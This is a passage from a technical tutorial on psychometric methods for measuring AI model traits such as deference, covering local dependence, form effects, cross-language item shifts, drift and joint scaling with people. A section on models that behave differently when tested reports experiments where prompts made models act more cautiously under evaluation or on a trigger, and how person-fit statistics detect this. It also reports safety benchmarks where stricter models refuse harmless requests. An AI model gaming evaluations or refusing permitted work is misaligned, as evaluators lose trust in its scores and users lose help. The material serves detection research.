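2. Use the fitted curves to draw a new table of the same size, with each answer drawn separately. This table satisfies local independence by construction.
3. Refit the model to the new table and compute Q3 for every pair.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times, and take as the threshold the value that only 5 per cent of the simulated pairs exceed in size.

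Even with independent items, this threshold will flag nine or ten of 190 pairs, so the tester should compare the count of flagged pairs with that number. To keep the chance of any false flag at 5 per cent, the tester can record the largest value in each simulated table and use the 95th percentile of those largest values as the threshold.

The simulation also treats related models as independent, so it predicts too few large Q3 values when the panel contains several versions of one base model. A simple safeguard is to keep one model from each family and check whether the same item pairs still stand out.

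### Two sets of results from AI

Li and colleagues computed Q3 for the item banks of ATLAS, their adaptive testing system.

| Benchmark | Mean Q3 | Pairs with adjusted Q3 above 0.20 | Pairs above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.004 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.011 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| ARC | 0.011 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| WinoGrande | 0.007 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

They conclude that local independence holds reasonably well and suggest shared templates or topics as the likely cause of the exceptions. The means near zero are weak support, since the average would be near zero anyway. The small shares of pairs with high values are better evidence, but they are not zero, and with thousands of models in the calibration, chance would almost never produce a value of 0.20. The shares may also understate the risk for an adaptive test. Dependence can inflate discrimination,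 and ATLAS favors items with high discrimination, so dependent pairs could be more common among the 41 items it typically selects from HellaSwag than in the whole bank.

These results don't apply to a test made of paraphrased attitude items. HellaSwag has thousands of items with different content, whereas in the example with five questions, 30 of the 190 item pairs (16 per cent) repeat the same content by design. Attitude items are also more likely to draw out views specific to one question. A model may have a firm position on assisted dying that its place on a general moral scale doesn't predict, and will repeat it in every paraphrase. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, is the closest of the five benchmarks to a deference test, and it has the most dependent pairs.

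The rubric data are a closer parallel, because criteria in the same rubric often overlap in wording. Yazdani and colleagues had 48 replies to each prompt. For each pair of criteria, they estimated each reply's quality from all the other criteria, so that the pair couldn't influence the estimate, and then correlated the pair's residuals. They set the threshold for these correlations using ten simulated tables per prompt.

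Across their four datasets, the fitted quality explained 73 to 85 per cent of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. Most of the excess was among criteria with similar wording. In the medical dataset, 23.5 per cent of the most similarly worded pairs had a Q3 above the threshold, compared with 11.6 per cent in the simulated data. Across all four datasets, the excess was between 3.4 and 11.9 percentage points for the most similar pairs and never more than 0.7 points for the least similar. Without the simulation, a tester who expected false flags on only 5 per cent of the similar pairs would have overstated the effect of wording.

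### Letting each cluster count once

When paraphrases nearly always get the same answer, the simplest remedy is to keep one item per cluster. The information is then

I = Σ a²P(1 − P), with one term per cluster,

which gives the correct standard error of 0.60 for the five questions. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which applies item response models to students' course results, instead prescribes merging any two courses whose Q3 is too high.

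Merging items is usually better than dropping them. If paraphrases correlate at 0.5, the 20 answers carry as much information as eight independent ones, and keeping only one form of each question reduces this to five. It also brings back the biases that the other forms cancelled. Averaging the answers to all forms of a question into one score between 0 and 1 avoids both problems, but the tester then has to compute the standard error from the spread of these scores across questions, because the usual formula is for single yes/no answers.

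### Resampling by cluster

The tester can also keep every answer and correct only the standard error. For each cluster, add up the residuals weighted by discrimination:

S = Σ a(x − P), over the items in the cluster.

The corrected standard error is

√(Σ S²) / I,

where the sum runs over clusters and I is the usual total information. In the example with perfect paraphrases, each S is 4 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 3 or −3, so the standard error is √45/11.25, or 0.60. If each item is its own cluster, the same formula gives 0.30.

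Resampling can also give the standard error of θ, without a formula. The tester repeatedly draws whole clusters at random with replacement, estimates θ from each resample, and takes the standard deviation of the estimates. Five clusters are too few for this method. If the model deferred on three of the five questions, about 9 per cent of the resamples would contain only 1s or only 0s, which give no finite estimate of θ.

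Even with several dozen clusters of items, whether a result is significant can depend on how the analysis corrects for clustering. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) studied which features of a question's text make it hard for language models, and whether these differ between STEM and other subjects. MMLU has 14,042 questions, but they come in 57 subject blocks with shared topics, sources and formats, so they put the effective sample size closer to 57. Allowing for the clusters typically increased their standard errors by a factor of 1.65. The overall difference between the two groups of subjects remained significant with a corrected formula (p = 0.0009), but not with a resampling method designed for few clusters (p = 0.06).

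### A shared effect for each cluster

The third remedy builds the clusters into the response model. Testers call a group of related items a testlet, and a testlet model adds a term that all the items in the group share:

P(1) = σ(a(θ − b + u)).

Here u is how far this respondent departs from its general position on this cluster. It has an average of 0 and a standard deviation σᵤ. The answers only have to be independent once both θ and u are known. With G clusters of equal size, the error variance is roughly

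1/I + σᵤ²/G.

If σᵤ is 0.5, the 20 items in five clusters have a standard error of about 0.37. Writing 36 more paraphrases of each question, for 200 items in all, reduces it only to 0.24. Software that ignores the clusters would report 0.09 for those 200 items. More paraphrases shrink only the first term, so shrinking the second requires more questions.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, used such a model for 17 open-weight language models that graded pupils' short answers in science. Each pupil's answer is an item, and a model scores 1 if its grade matches the expert's. Several items share a question, so a grader that misunderstands the question may misgrade many of them. The response model is

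P(1) = σ(θ − b + u),

with a separate u for each combination of grader and question. It has no discriminations, because 17 graders would give too little data to estimate one for every pupil's answer.

Without constraints, the extra terms would absorb differences that belong to θ. Cong and colleagues centre u at zero across the graders for each question and penalise large values of u five times as heavily as large values of θ. This penalty sets in advance how much dependence the model can attribute to questions. With more data, a tester could estimate σᵤ instead.

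To check stability, they split the pupils' answers into two halves and estimated the graders' abilities from each. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99 or higher on both datasets. But they split the answers within each question, so both halves contained the same questions. This shows that the abilities are stable for new answers to those questions, but not whether they are stable for new questions. For a trait test, the tester should keep all the answers to a question in the same half.

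### Counting the traits

A second trait also makes residuals correlate. In the *Cookbook*'s simulations, data with two dimensions produced more Q3 violations under every method. The pattern of flagged pairs can help identify the cause. Small groups of similar items suggest clusters, while two broad groups with different content suggest two traits. If residuals correlate positively among items with the same keying and negatively between items with opposite keying, the likely cause is a habit of saying yes.

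Four standard tools help to decide how many traits a test needs:

- Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that can reproduce the correlations among items or tests.
- Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the factor of the same rank in random data of the same size.
- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how far the fitted model is from the observed correlations, and values below 0.06 conventionally count as a close fit.
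- The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a model with no correlations at all, and values above 0.95 conventionally count as acceptable.

None of these tools identifies a factor, so one strong factor with an excellent fit can still be a habit of saying yes.

### What eight safety benchmarks measure

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the positions of 134 models on the eight safety benchmarks they had calibrated. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance, two explained 69 per cent, and three explained 77 per cent. The one-factor model fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. The CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three.

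They call the first factor refusal strictness. Models' positions on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with positions on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more of these harmless ones.

A plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is hard to interpret because it partly cancels the strictness they all measure. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the sign of OR-Bench-Hard, the average correlation among the three benchmarks rose from −0.18 to 0.78. A test of 25 adaptively chosen items then reproduced the models' ranking on the combined score at 0.96, up from 0.79. The resulting average is a coherent measure of strictness, but a high score is no longer simply good,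 because it includes needless refusals.

The other two factors are less clear. "Truthfulness" combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. "Contextual harm" combines AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, with a benchmark of health questions, and correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness. The factors also match the scoring methods. Language-model judges scored all four strictness benchmarks, searches for set phrases scored both contextual harm benchmarks, and other methods scored the two truthfulness benchmarks. Scoring differences could therefore account for part of the separation between factors, and rescoring all the replies with one judge would test this. The negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are harder to explain by scoring, since they occur among benchmarks with similar judges and fit what the tests measure.

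Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not settle whether there are two factors or three. One version of parallel analysis kept three and another kept two, and the RMSEA never indicated a close fit. They also fitted models with one to four traits directly to 5,055 items and tested them on AI models left out of the fit. Adding a second trait improved the log-likelihood of those AI models' answers by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. The BIC was lowest with two traits. They treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion and use the third factor to describe further structure.

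### When one number is enough

A single score can be adequate even when there is statistical evidence for a second trait. Paquin and Jain fitted a two-ability model to 1,000 language models' answers on MMLU, with one ability for STEM subjects and another for the rest. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, reliably below 1, and the model predicted held-out answers better than a one-ability model did. But the gain was small, at 243.6 units of log-likelihood over about 700,000 answers, or 0.0003 per answer. A single score therefore loses little in most comparisons between models on MMLU, but it can hide a trade-off on the safety benchmarks.

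A tester can make a similar comparison with a small trait test by scoring two topics separately. Measurement error lowers the correlation between the two scores, and the usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2).

Suppose a longer version of the deference test gives separate scores for medical and historical claims, each with a reliability of 0.8, and the scores correlate at 0.6 across 56 models. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to 0.75. The 95 per cent interval for the observed correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.74, so the corrected value could lie between 0.50 and 0.93. A single deference score would serve most purposes if the corrected value were near 0.93, but if it were near 0.50, a single score would hide models that defer on medical claims but not on historical ones. With only 56 models,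 the tester should report both scores.

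## Testing whether the trait is stable across wording, language and time

To find out whether a model's deference depends on how the questions are asked, the tester has to change the wording, language or system prompt and compare the scores. Scoring medical and historical items separately only shows whether deference depends on the topic. If all the items share a wording, language or system prompt, it may push every answer in the same direction, and checks on the residuals can't detect that kind of influence.

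### Three ways a form can affect scores

Suppose a tester gives three models two forms of the deference test. The user's claim comes before the question in form 1 and after it in form 2.

| Model | Estimated θ, form 1 | Estimated θ, form 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.6 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The average change is 0.4, but A and B moved by more than that and C by less, so C falls from first place to second. If every model had moved by 0.4, the ranking would be the same in both forms, and the shift would matter only to a tester who compares scores with a fixed threshold or with scores from another form. With only 20 items, chance could produce differences this large between the models' changes, so a tester needs more models and more forms to be sure.

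A form can also affect some items differently from others. If form 2 makes medical claims sound more official and historical claims less so, models may defer on more medical items and fewer historical ones. The total score can then stay the same even though the test measures something different.

All three effects fit inside the logistic curve:

P(1) = σ(a(θ + f + g − b − h)).

Here f is the form's effect on every model, g is its extra effect on this model, and h is the shift it causes in this item's cut-point. To separate these effects from θ and b, the tester requires each to average zero over the forms. For each form, g must also average zero over the models, and h over the items. In the table, f is −0.2 for form 1 and 0.2 for form 2, while C's g is 0.2 for form 1 and −0.2 for form 2.

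Forms may also differ in how sharply they separate respondents. For AI models that rate texts, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) therefore gives each version of the rating prompt its own discrimination and cut-points but keeps each text's quality the same across versions.

No analysis of a single form can separate f and g from θ. Jo and Wilson (2025) prove this in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* for a model of accuracy with a phrasing effect. Raising the true accuracy by any amount and lowering the phrasing effect by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. They also compared benchmarks' original wordings with averages over many rewordings, using seven small open-weight models and eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, the original wording gave a systematically different accuracy, by up to 15 percentage points.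 The direction of the difference varied between models, which can change their rankings. On a rhyming task, for example, the original wording understated one Llama model's accuracy and overstated that of a Qwen and a Gemma model.

Evaluation with multiple prompts was already established by 2024. That year, Mizrahi and colleagues showed that rewording the instructions could change how models ranked on a leaderboard. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also cites a 2024 paper by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone produced a 76-point spread in accuracy. These results showed that a score from one prompt could be misleading. Later work adds ways to include the effect of wording and formatting in the margin of error.

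### What one form does to the margin of error

Suppose that a change of form moves a model's position by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, so f and g together have a variance of 0.25. If the tester divides the items equally among F forms, the standard error is roughly

√(1/I + 0.25/F),

where I is the total information from the items. For the invented test, I is 11.25 at θ = 0. With one form for all 20 items, the standard error is √(0.089 + 0.25), or 0.58, nearly twice the 0.30 that the usual formula gives. More items shrink only the first term, so the standard error can never fall below 0.5. With five forms, each used for four items, it is √(0.089 + 0.05), or 0.37, and the test still takes only 20 calls.

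This approximation treats the form effects as independent of the chance variation in the answers, assumes that the estimate moves by the average form effect, and ignores h. It also uses the information at θ = 0, even though the forms move the model away from there. This matters little because at a distance of 0.5 the information is 9.8, which raises the chance part of the standard error only from 0.30 to 0.32.

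An interval that ignores the form contains the right value less often as the test gets longer. On the invented test with one form, the usual interval of ±0.58 contains the model's average position over all forms about 68 per cent of the time, instead of 95. With 200 items in the same form, the interval shrinks to ±0.18 and contains that position only about 28 per cent of the time. Messing found the same pattern in simulations and in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of AI replies.

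### More items or more forms

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, divides the variance of scores among its sources and predicts how reliable a different design would be. Its main summary is the generalizability coefficient:

G = Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + error variance).

G is close to 1 when the differences between models would mostly remain if the tester used other items and forms. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) distinguishes two versions of G. If the tester only wants to rank models that all answered the same forms, the error variance includes g but not f, because f shifts all their scores equally. If the level of the score matters, as with a pass mark, the error variance includes both, and this version is called the dependability coefficient.

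The table applies the first version to the invented test. It assumes that the panel's positions have a variance of 1, that all of the 0.25 comes from g, and that the test measures every model as precisely as it measures a model at θ = 0.

| Items | Forms | Standard error | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
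| 20 | 20 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| 80 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

Going from one form to five improves the score more than any number of extra items would. With five forms, the items contribute more to the error variance (0.089) than the forms do (0.05). A tester should compare the two contributions and use the next calls to add items or forms, depending on which contributes more.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured a ceiling of this kind on benchmarks where an AI judge rates other models' replies. Judges take the place of forms in the formula, because each judge may favour different models. On AlpacaEval 2, a single judge needed 153 items to match the reliability of two judges with 30. On MT-Bench, a single judge could not raise G above 0.60 with any number of items. That ceiling came from a pool of nine judges, including one Anand chose because it was weak. With only the six current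 judges, the ceiling was 0.80. The coefficient therefore depends on which judges, or which forms, the tester counts as acceptable.

Changing the format can help more than averaging. When Anand's judges chose between two replies instead of rating each one, the ceiling rose to 0.99, although they also favoured whichever reply came first.

Form effects aren't always large. Messing found that wording accounted for only 2.7 per cent of the variance in an analysis of MMLU, where accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across four versions of the prompt. The standard deviation of 0.5 in the invented example is assumed, and a tester should replace it with a measured value. Measuring it takes a pilot study in which several models answer the same items in every form. The tester scores each model separately in each form, removes the model and form averages, and subtracts the variance expected from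 chance. The remainder is an estimate of the variance of g.

A pilot with few forms gives only a rough estimate of the variance between them. In Kishore's worked example, which uses simulated ratings, the 95 per cent interval for the variance between four prompts ran from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases, checked by two experts to make sure none changes what the test measures.

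A high G, like a high Cronbach's alpha, doesn't show that the score measures the intended trait. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into all the simulated AI raters. This preference counted as signal and raised G because all the raters shared it.

### Items that change in translation

Spreading the forms over the items averages out f and g, but it doesn't show which items a form has changed. For that, testers look for differential item functioning, which means that an item behaves differently in two groups of respondents with the same trait level. Here the groups can be the same models answering in two languages, and the test works as follows:

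1. Estimate every item's cut-point separately in each language.
2. Choose some items that appear to work the same way in both languages, called anchors, and use the average difference between their cut-points to put both languages on one scale.
3. For each remaining item, subtract that average difference from the item's own difference and divide the result by its standard error.
4. Adjust for the number of items tested.

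Suppose the anchors' cut-points are 0.4 higher in Swahili than in English, and another item's is 1.3 higher. The language as a whole accounts for 0.4 of that item's shift, and the remaining 0.9 is specific to the item. Small panels of models are enough to detect only large shifts. With 56 models normally distributed around an item like those in the invented test, the item-specific difference has to be at least about 0.6 to be significant, even before the adjustment in step 4.

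*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) applied this test to two translated benchmarks. 102 models answered MGSM, a set of 250 mathematical word problems in 11 languages, and 103 models answered a 400-item version of MMLU in seven languages. The anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. Of the other items, 48.3 per cent on MGSM and 31.8 per cent on MMLU had a significantly different cut-point from the English version. The rate was highest in Swahili, at 63 per cent on MGSM and 69 per cent on MMLU.

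These percentages leave out the anchors, which are the most stable items. If all the anchors are unaffected, the shares of the whole benchmarks are about 36 and 24 per cent, which is still substantial. The average shift among the tested items was more than one unit on both benchmarks.

Item discrimination changed much more across languages than item difficulty. Dhar and colleagues compared the item rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. On MGSM, W was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination under the 2PL. Within each language, discriminations estimated from two halves of the panel agreed well, so poor estimates don't explain the gap.

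On MMLU, Dhar and colleagues chose items using the items' parameters in one language, then used those items to rank held-out models in another. The rankings typically correlated at 0.88 with those from the full test under the Rasch model, and at 0.78 under the 2PL, which also estimates each item's discrimination. This counts against relying on discrimination when a test has to work in several languages, even though it improved item selection on the English safety benchmarks. A tester who picks the most discriminating items in English should estimate their discriminations again in every other language.

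All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models may be less affected by translation. But the questions in both benchmarks have correct answers, which should make them easier to translate than attitude items. Within MMLU, difficulty was more stable for science questions than for questions on business, the humanities and social science.

### Profiles and political scores across languages

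In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. Most models' scores changed little between repeats in the same language. Switching language raised some of a model's scores and lowered others, and the pattern differed between models. Subtracting one constant per language therefore would not make the Chinese and English scores comparable.

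Each model was still recognisable. A program trained on the English results could identify which of the nine models had produced a set of Chinese results with up to 78 per cent accuracy, against 11 per cent for guessing. When trained on Chinese and tested on English, it reached 73 per cent. This is good evidence of stable differences between models, but the differences need not be in the traits. Within a language, models could be identified 67 to 78 per cent of the time just from which questions they failed to answer, and a stable habit of saying yes would also make a model recognisable.

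Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight Gemma and Qwen models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and two scales from −10 to 10. Each model answered in 300 configurations sampled from combinations of 14 languages, several instructions, answer labels, option orders and introductory texts. Language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. One 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had a left-leaning average economic score of −2.73. It scored −7.42 when told to argue as a Marxist and 6.94 when told to favour free markets. A language effect of under a point is too small to put this model's leftward lean in doubt, but it could change the order of two models with similar scores.

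A score near the centre may mean only that the model's answers don't depend on the statements. Debevc and colleagues counted how often a model's answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction, with 50 per cent expected by chance. The smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, scored 50 per cent on both scales, and no political role they assigned to it changed that. The largest scored about 70 per cent without any role. A tester who finds a central score should therefore check whether instructing the model to take a clear position moves it. If it doesn't, the score probably doesn't measure moderation.

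Two common ways to make scores look more stable can mislead. Lowering the temperature reduced the randomness in the larger models' answers but made them more sensitive to wording, so the total variation hardly changed. When the Qwen models reasoned before answering, the spread of their positions across forms, measured as an area on the two scales, fell by about half. Their average economic score also moved 0.33 points to the left, so the less variable score was not simply a more precise estimate of the same position. The runs with and without reasoning used different sampling settings, which may explain part of the change.

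### Silent updates

A score can also go out of date. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked one provider's model the same TruthfulQA questions two months apart, and its scored answers differed on 33.6 per cent of them. Ordinary variation for that model would have produced differences on about 2 per cent, so its behaviour had changed while its name stayed the same.

The comparison needs a baseline for the particular model and scoring method. Across the models tested repeatedly, the typical disagreement between successive collections was 25 per cent on TruthfulQA, where a small change in wording can push an answer over the scoring threshold. It was 2.8 per cent on Do-Not-Answer, which uses a more stable scoring method. A difference of 30 per cent could therefore be close to normal on TruthfulQA but a clear sign of change on Do-Not-Answer.

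Comparing answers item by item can reveal changes that the trait score doesn't show. A 40-item test couldn't separate the positions of some pairs of models on any of the eight benchmarks, but the typical pair among them still got different scores on 1,052 individual items. Testers should keep the raw answers and repeat a fixed set of items before comparing an old score with a new one.

Drift can also be mistaken for an effect of wording. Shao and colleagues tested one version of their instructions in April 2026 and a second in June. They acknowledge that the differences in answers may come from the wording or from changes in the models. Using the first version again in June would have separated the two explanations.

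Software that stores and reuses replies can hide all variation in a model's answers. When Anand repeated each judgement, the service that passed requests to the models returned a stored copy of the earlier reply in 99.8 per cent of cases. The models appeared perfectly consistent until Anand checked the replies' identification codes.

### Models that behave differently when tested

A model may also recognise a test and behave more cautiously than it does in ordinary use. Testers use person-fit statistics to look for unusual test behaviour in people. These statistics measure how unlikely a respondent's pattern of answers is, given their estimated position. Pupils who copy answers or fill in a form carelessly tend to produce unlikely patterns, such as failing easy questions and passing hard ones.

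The most common one, l_z, starts with the log-probability of the answers,

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)],

and compares it with what the curves predict for a respondent at that position:

l_z = (l − expected l) / (standard deviation of l).

A strongly negative l_z means the pattern of answers is improbable. The invented test can't produce one, because its items are identical and every pattern with the same total is equally likely. Suppose instead that ten items have a cut-point of −1 and the other ten have a cut-point of 1, all with a = 1.5. A model at θ = 0 should defer on about eight of the first ten and two of the others, and if it defers on exactly eight and two, its l_z is −0.2. A model that defers on five of each also has a total of 10 and a θ estimate of 0, but its l_z is −3.7.

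Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on HarmBench with system prompts that told models they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Some prompts applied to every item, while others applied only to the category of harm where the model was weakest or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers set the threshold so that l_z would flag 10 per cent of 171 unaltered models. With each of three prompt wordings, it flagged 80 to 100 per cent of the runs with selective prompts, but only 35 per cent of those where the prompt applied to every item.

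l_z is less effective when a model becomes more cautious on all items, because the model's estimated position also rises and its answers look normal for the new position. Comparing the new estimate with an earlier one works better. Uniform prompts typically raised the estimate by 1.69 units, and comparing a 40-item test with the model's earlier position flagged 84 per cent of those runs. Selective prompts raised the estimate by only about 0.3, which is harder to detect by comparison, but using both methods caught 94 to 97 per cent of each kind of run.

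These rates come from about 30 runs of each kind, and the models were following a simple instruction. A model trained to hide its behaviour could produce a less conspicuous pattern. False alarms can also outnumber real cases when real cases are rare. If five models in a panel of 100 changed their behaviour selectively, l_z would flag four or five of them along with nine or ten unaltered models.

Comparing a score with an earlier one also assumes that the earlier score reflected ordinary behaviour. If the model recognised both tests, both scores would have the same error. One remedy is to treat the appearance of a test as another feature of the form, presenting some items as normal requests and others as part of an announced evaluation. Debevc and colleagues did something similar when they added a notice based on the political test's own disclaimer to half of their configurations. Most models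 moved slightly towards the centre, but the effect was not uniform.

### One position or a family of positions

So far, we have treated the form of a question as noise around a model's fixed position. Jo and Wilson make this explicit by assuming that the effects of wording average zero across all natural ways of asking a question. A model's ability is then its average over those wordings, and using more of them brings the estimate closer to that average.

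Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, argue that preferences are better described as a family of stances, one for each context. They asked five models to choose from pairs of countries, on questions such as which has the more interesting culture, and from pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives or receiving money. The models answered either directly or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Llama 3.3 70B's country choices changed significantly in 37 per cent of the comparisons between contexts. They changed significantly in 10 per cent of the comparisons between paraphrases and in 5 per cent of those between temperatures, and the latter is about what chance alone would produce. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model traded one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another.

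Some of their results fit a single position better. A model's ranking of all 50 outcomes correlated at 0.96 on average between contexts. Much of that agreement comes from easy comparisons, such as preferring almost anything to nuclear war, and the order of outcomes involving human lives was less stable. All five models also shifted towards countries in the Global South, relative to their own averages, when writing a video script. A shift that every model shares is an f effect, which leaves the ranking of models unchanged.

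*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) also gives some support for a stable trait. Rewording the prompts had a moderate effect on the values that models reported holding, but little effect on the values that guided their choices in described situations. This doesn't contradict Trhlik and colleagues, because a new wording is a smaller change than a new task.

Both sides can use the same equation. A model's position in a context is θ + f + g, and they disagree about whether g is an error to average away or part of what the tester wants to know. More data could settle this for a given trait in three ways:

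- The correlation between models' positions in two contexts, corrected for chance error, shows how large g is. If θ has a variance of 1, a variance of 0.25 for g gives a correlation of 0.8, and a variance of 1 gives 0.5. A value near 1 favours a single trait.
- New items and new paraphrases within the same context show whether g is repeatable. If a model defers more than expected in school essays on one set of items but not on the next, g was a disturbance. If it does so on every set, it has a separate position for essays.
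- Predictions for new answers in a context show which score is more useful. If the average over other contexts predicts them as well as a score from that context does, one θ is enough.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) places each item of a values questionnaire in 625 contexts, covering every combination of four features with five levels each. If the features' effects simply add up, a few numbers describe a model's positions across all the contexts. If the effects depend on the combination, the tester can't predict a model's position in an untested context from the tested ones.

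On present evidence, a single θ with a wider margin of error is reasonable when the forms are paraphrases. When the contexts are different tasks, a tester should report a position for each task until the correlations show that one is enough, because an average can hide the context that matters most. For example, a model at −1 in four contexts and 2 in a fifth averages −0.4, which looks better than the panel's average, but it would side with the mistaken user on 19 of the 20 items in the fifth context.

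## Placing AI models on a scale shared with people

A deference score of −0.4 places a model slightly below the average of the models in the panel. To compare the model with people, a tester needs both groups on one scale. The usual method is joint scaling, in which people and models answer some of the same items and the tester uses these shared items to align the two groups' scales. It works only if the shared items have the same cut-point and discrimination in both groups.

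### How shared items link two groups

Suppose a tester gives the invented deference test to people as well as models and calibrates it separately in each group. The models' scale has its usual zero and unit, and the people's scale has the average person at 0. For models, the Great Wall item has a = 1.5 and b = 0. For people, it has a* = 0.75 and b* = 1 on their own scale. A person at θ* then belongs at d + kθ* on the models' scale, where

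k = a*/a and d = b − kb*.

Here k is 0.5 and d is −0.5, so the average person is half a unit less deferential than a model at 0. This fits the answers, since the average person and a model at −0.5 both have a 0.32 chance of deferring on this item.

With one shared item, some d and k always make the two curves match, so the tester can't check whether the item works the same way in both groups. A second shared item allows that check. If the goldfish item has a* = 0.75 and b* = −1 for people, it gives d = +0.5, which makes the average person more deferential than a model at 0. The two items give conflicting results, probably because the tester chose facts that the models know, while a person who agrees that goldfish forget everything within three seconds may simply believe it.

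If half of the 20 items behaved like the first and half like the second, a joint fit would place the average person at about 0. The fitted curves would give that person a 0.50 chance of deferring on every item, when the true chances are 0.32 on half the items and 0.68 on the other half.

A shift that affects all the shared items equally is harder to detect. If ignorance made people half a unit more likely to defer on every item, all the items would give the same d, so the check would not reveal the shift even though the average person would be placed half a unit too high.

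### The debate about voters and legislators

Political scientists developed joint scaling to find out whether legislators hold positions close to those of their constituents. Christopher Achen pointed out in 1978 that a high correlation between the two groups' positions doesn't show this, because the correlation could be perfect even if every legislator were far to the right of their own voters. Measuring distance requires a common scale, so researchers began to ask survey respondents how they would vote on bills that Congress had already voted on.

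Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013), in *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, tested the assumption behind this method on two existing datasets. The first had 27 survey questions that described Senate votes, and the second had 17 questions linked to positions elected officials had taken. They fitted each dataset twice, first using the same curves on the shared items for both groups, then using separate curves for each group. The table shows the share of answers to the shared items that each fit predicted correctly.

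| Dataset and group | Same curves | Separate curves |
|---|---|---|
| First, senators | 81.4% | 88.3% |
| First, survey respondents | 75.9% | 76.0% |
| Second, elected officials | 82.3% | 88.4% |
| Second, survey respondents | 81.9% | 82.0% |

Statistical tests strongly rejected equal curves in both datasets. With thousands of respondents, such tests can detect differences too small to matter, but a loss of six or seven percentage points is not small. Nearly all of the loss was among the politicians. Survey respondents far outnumbered them, so the shared curves fitted the respondents well and the politicians poorly.

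Lewis and Tausanovitch also measured how precisely the data determined the distance between the groups. In the first dataset, moving all the senators by half a standard deviation of the scale, or nearly doubling their spread, worsened the fit about as much as forcing the curves to be equal. A researcher who accepts the misfit from equal curves therefore has no good reason to rule out these other placements of the senators, which would change the conclusions about who represents whom.

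They suspect that survey respondents and senators face different tasks. A respondent makes a quick judgement from a short description, while a senator has staff, lobbyists and colleagues to explain what a bill would do and what a vote would signal. A language model that reads a summary of a bill is in much the same position as the survey respondent. Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites*, also warned that researchers had paid too little attention to how much joint estimates depend on modelling assumptions and the choice of data.

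### 43 models beside legislators, justices and voters

A study revised in 2026 compared 43 language models with American legislators, Supreme Court judges and voters. The researchers told the models to play each role. As legislators, the models voted yea or nay or abstained. As judges, they chose "Side A", "Side B" or "Neither". As voters, they supported or opposed a policy in a single word.

| Group | Items | People | Models | Where the models landed |
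|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress since 2007 | 1,221 bills | 1,327 | 42 | Mostly between the two parties |
| Supreme Court, 2006–2026 | 1,749 cases | 16 | 40 | From near the centre to left of the most liberal justices |
| Voters, 2022 | 46 survey questions | 60,000 | 41 | Left of the average woman, some left of the average strong Democrat |

For Congress, the researchers fitted two dimensions with W-NOMINATE, a version of Poole and Rosenthal's program. For the Court, they fitted a one-dimensional Bayesian ideal-point model, with Antonin Scalia anchoring the conservative end and Ruth Bader Ginsburg the liberal end. For voters, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the answers that varies most between respondents. This sum accounted for 32 per cent of the variation.

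On the voters' scale, strong Republicans averaged about +4.2 and strong Democrats about −3. All the models scored below zero. GPT-4o was among the most liberal. The most conservative models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

A model that scores to the left of strong Democrats may still hold mild views on individual issues. Each question has only two answers, so someone who mildly supports a carbon tax gets the same score on that question as someone who strongly supports it. A model gets an extreme overall score by giving the liberal answer to more of the heavily weighted questions than most Democrats do.

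### A finding about the models or about the scales

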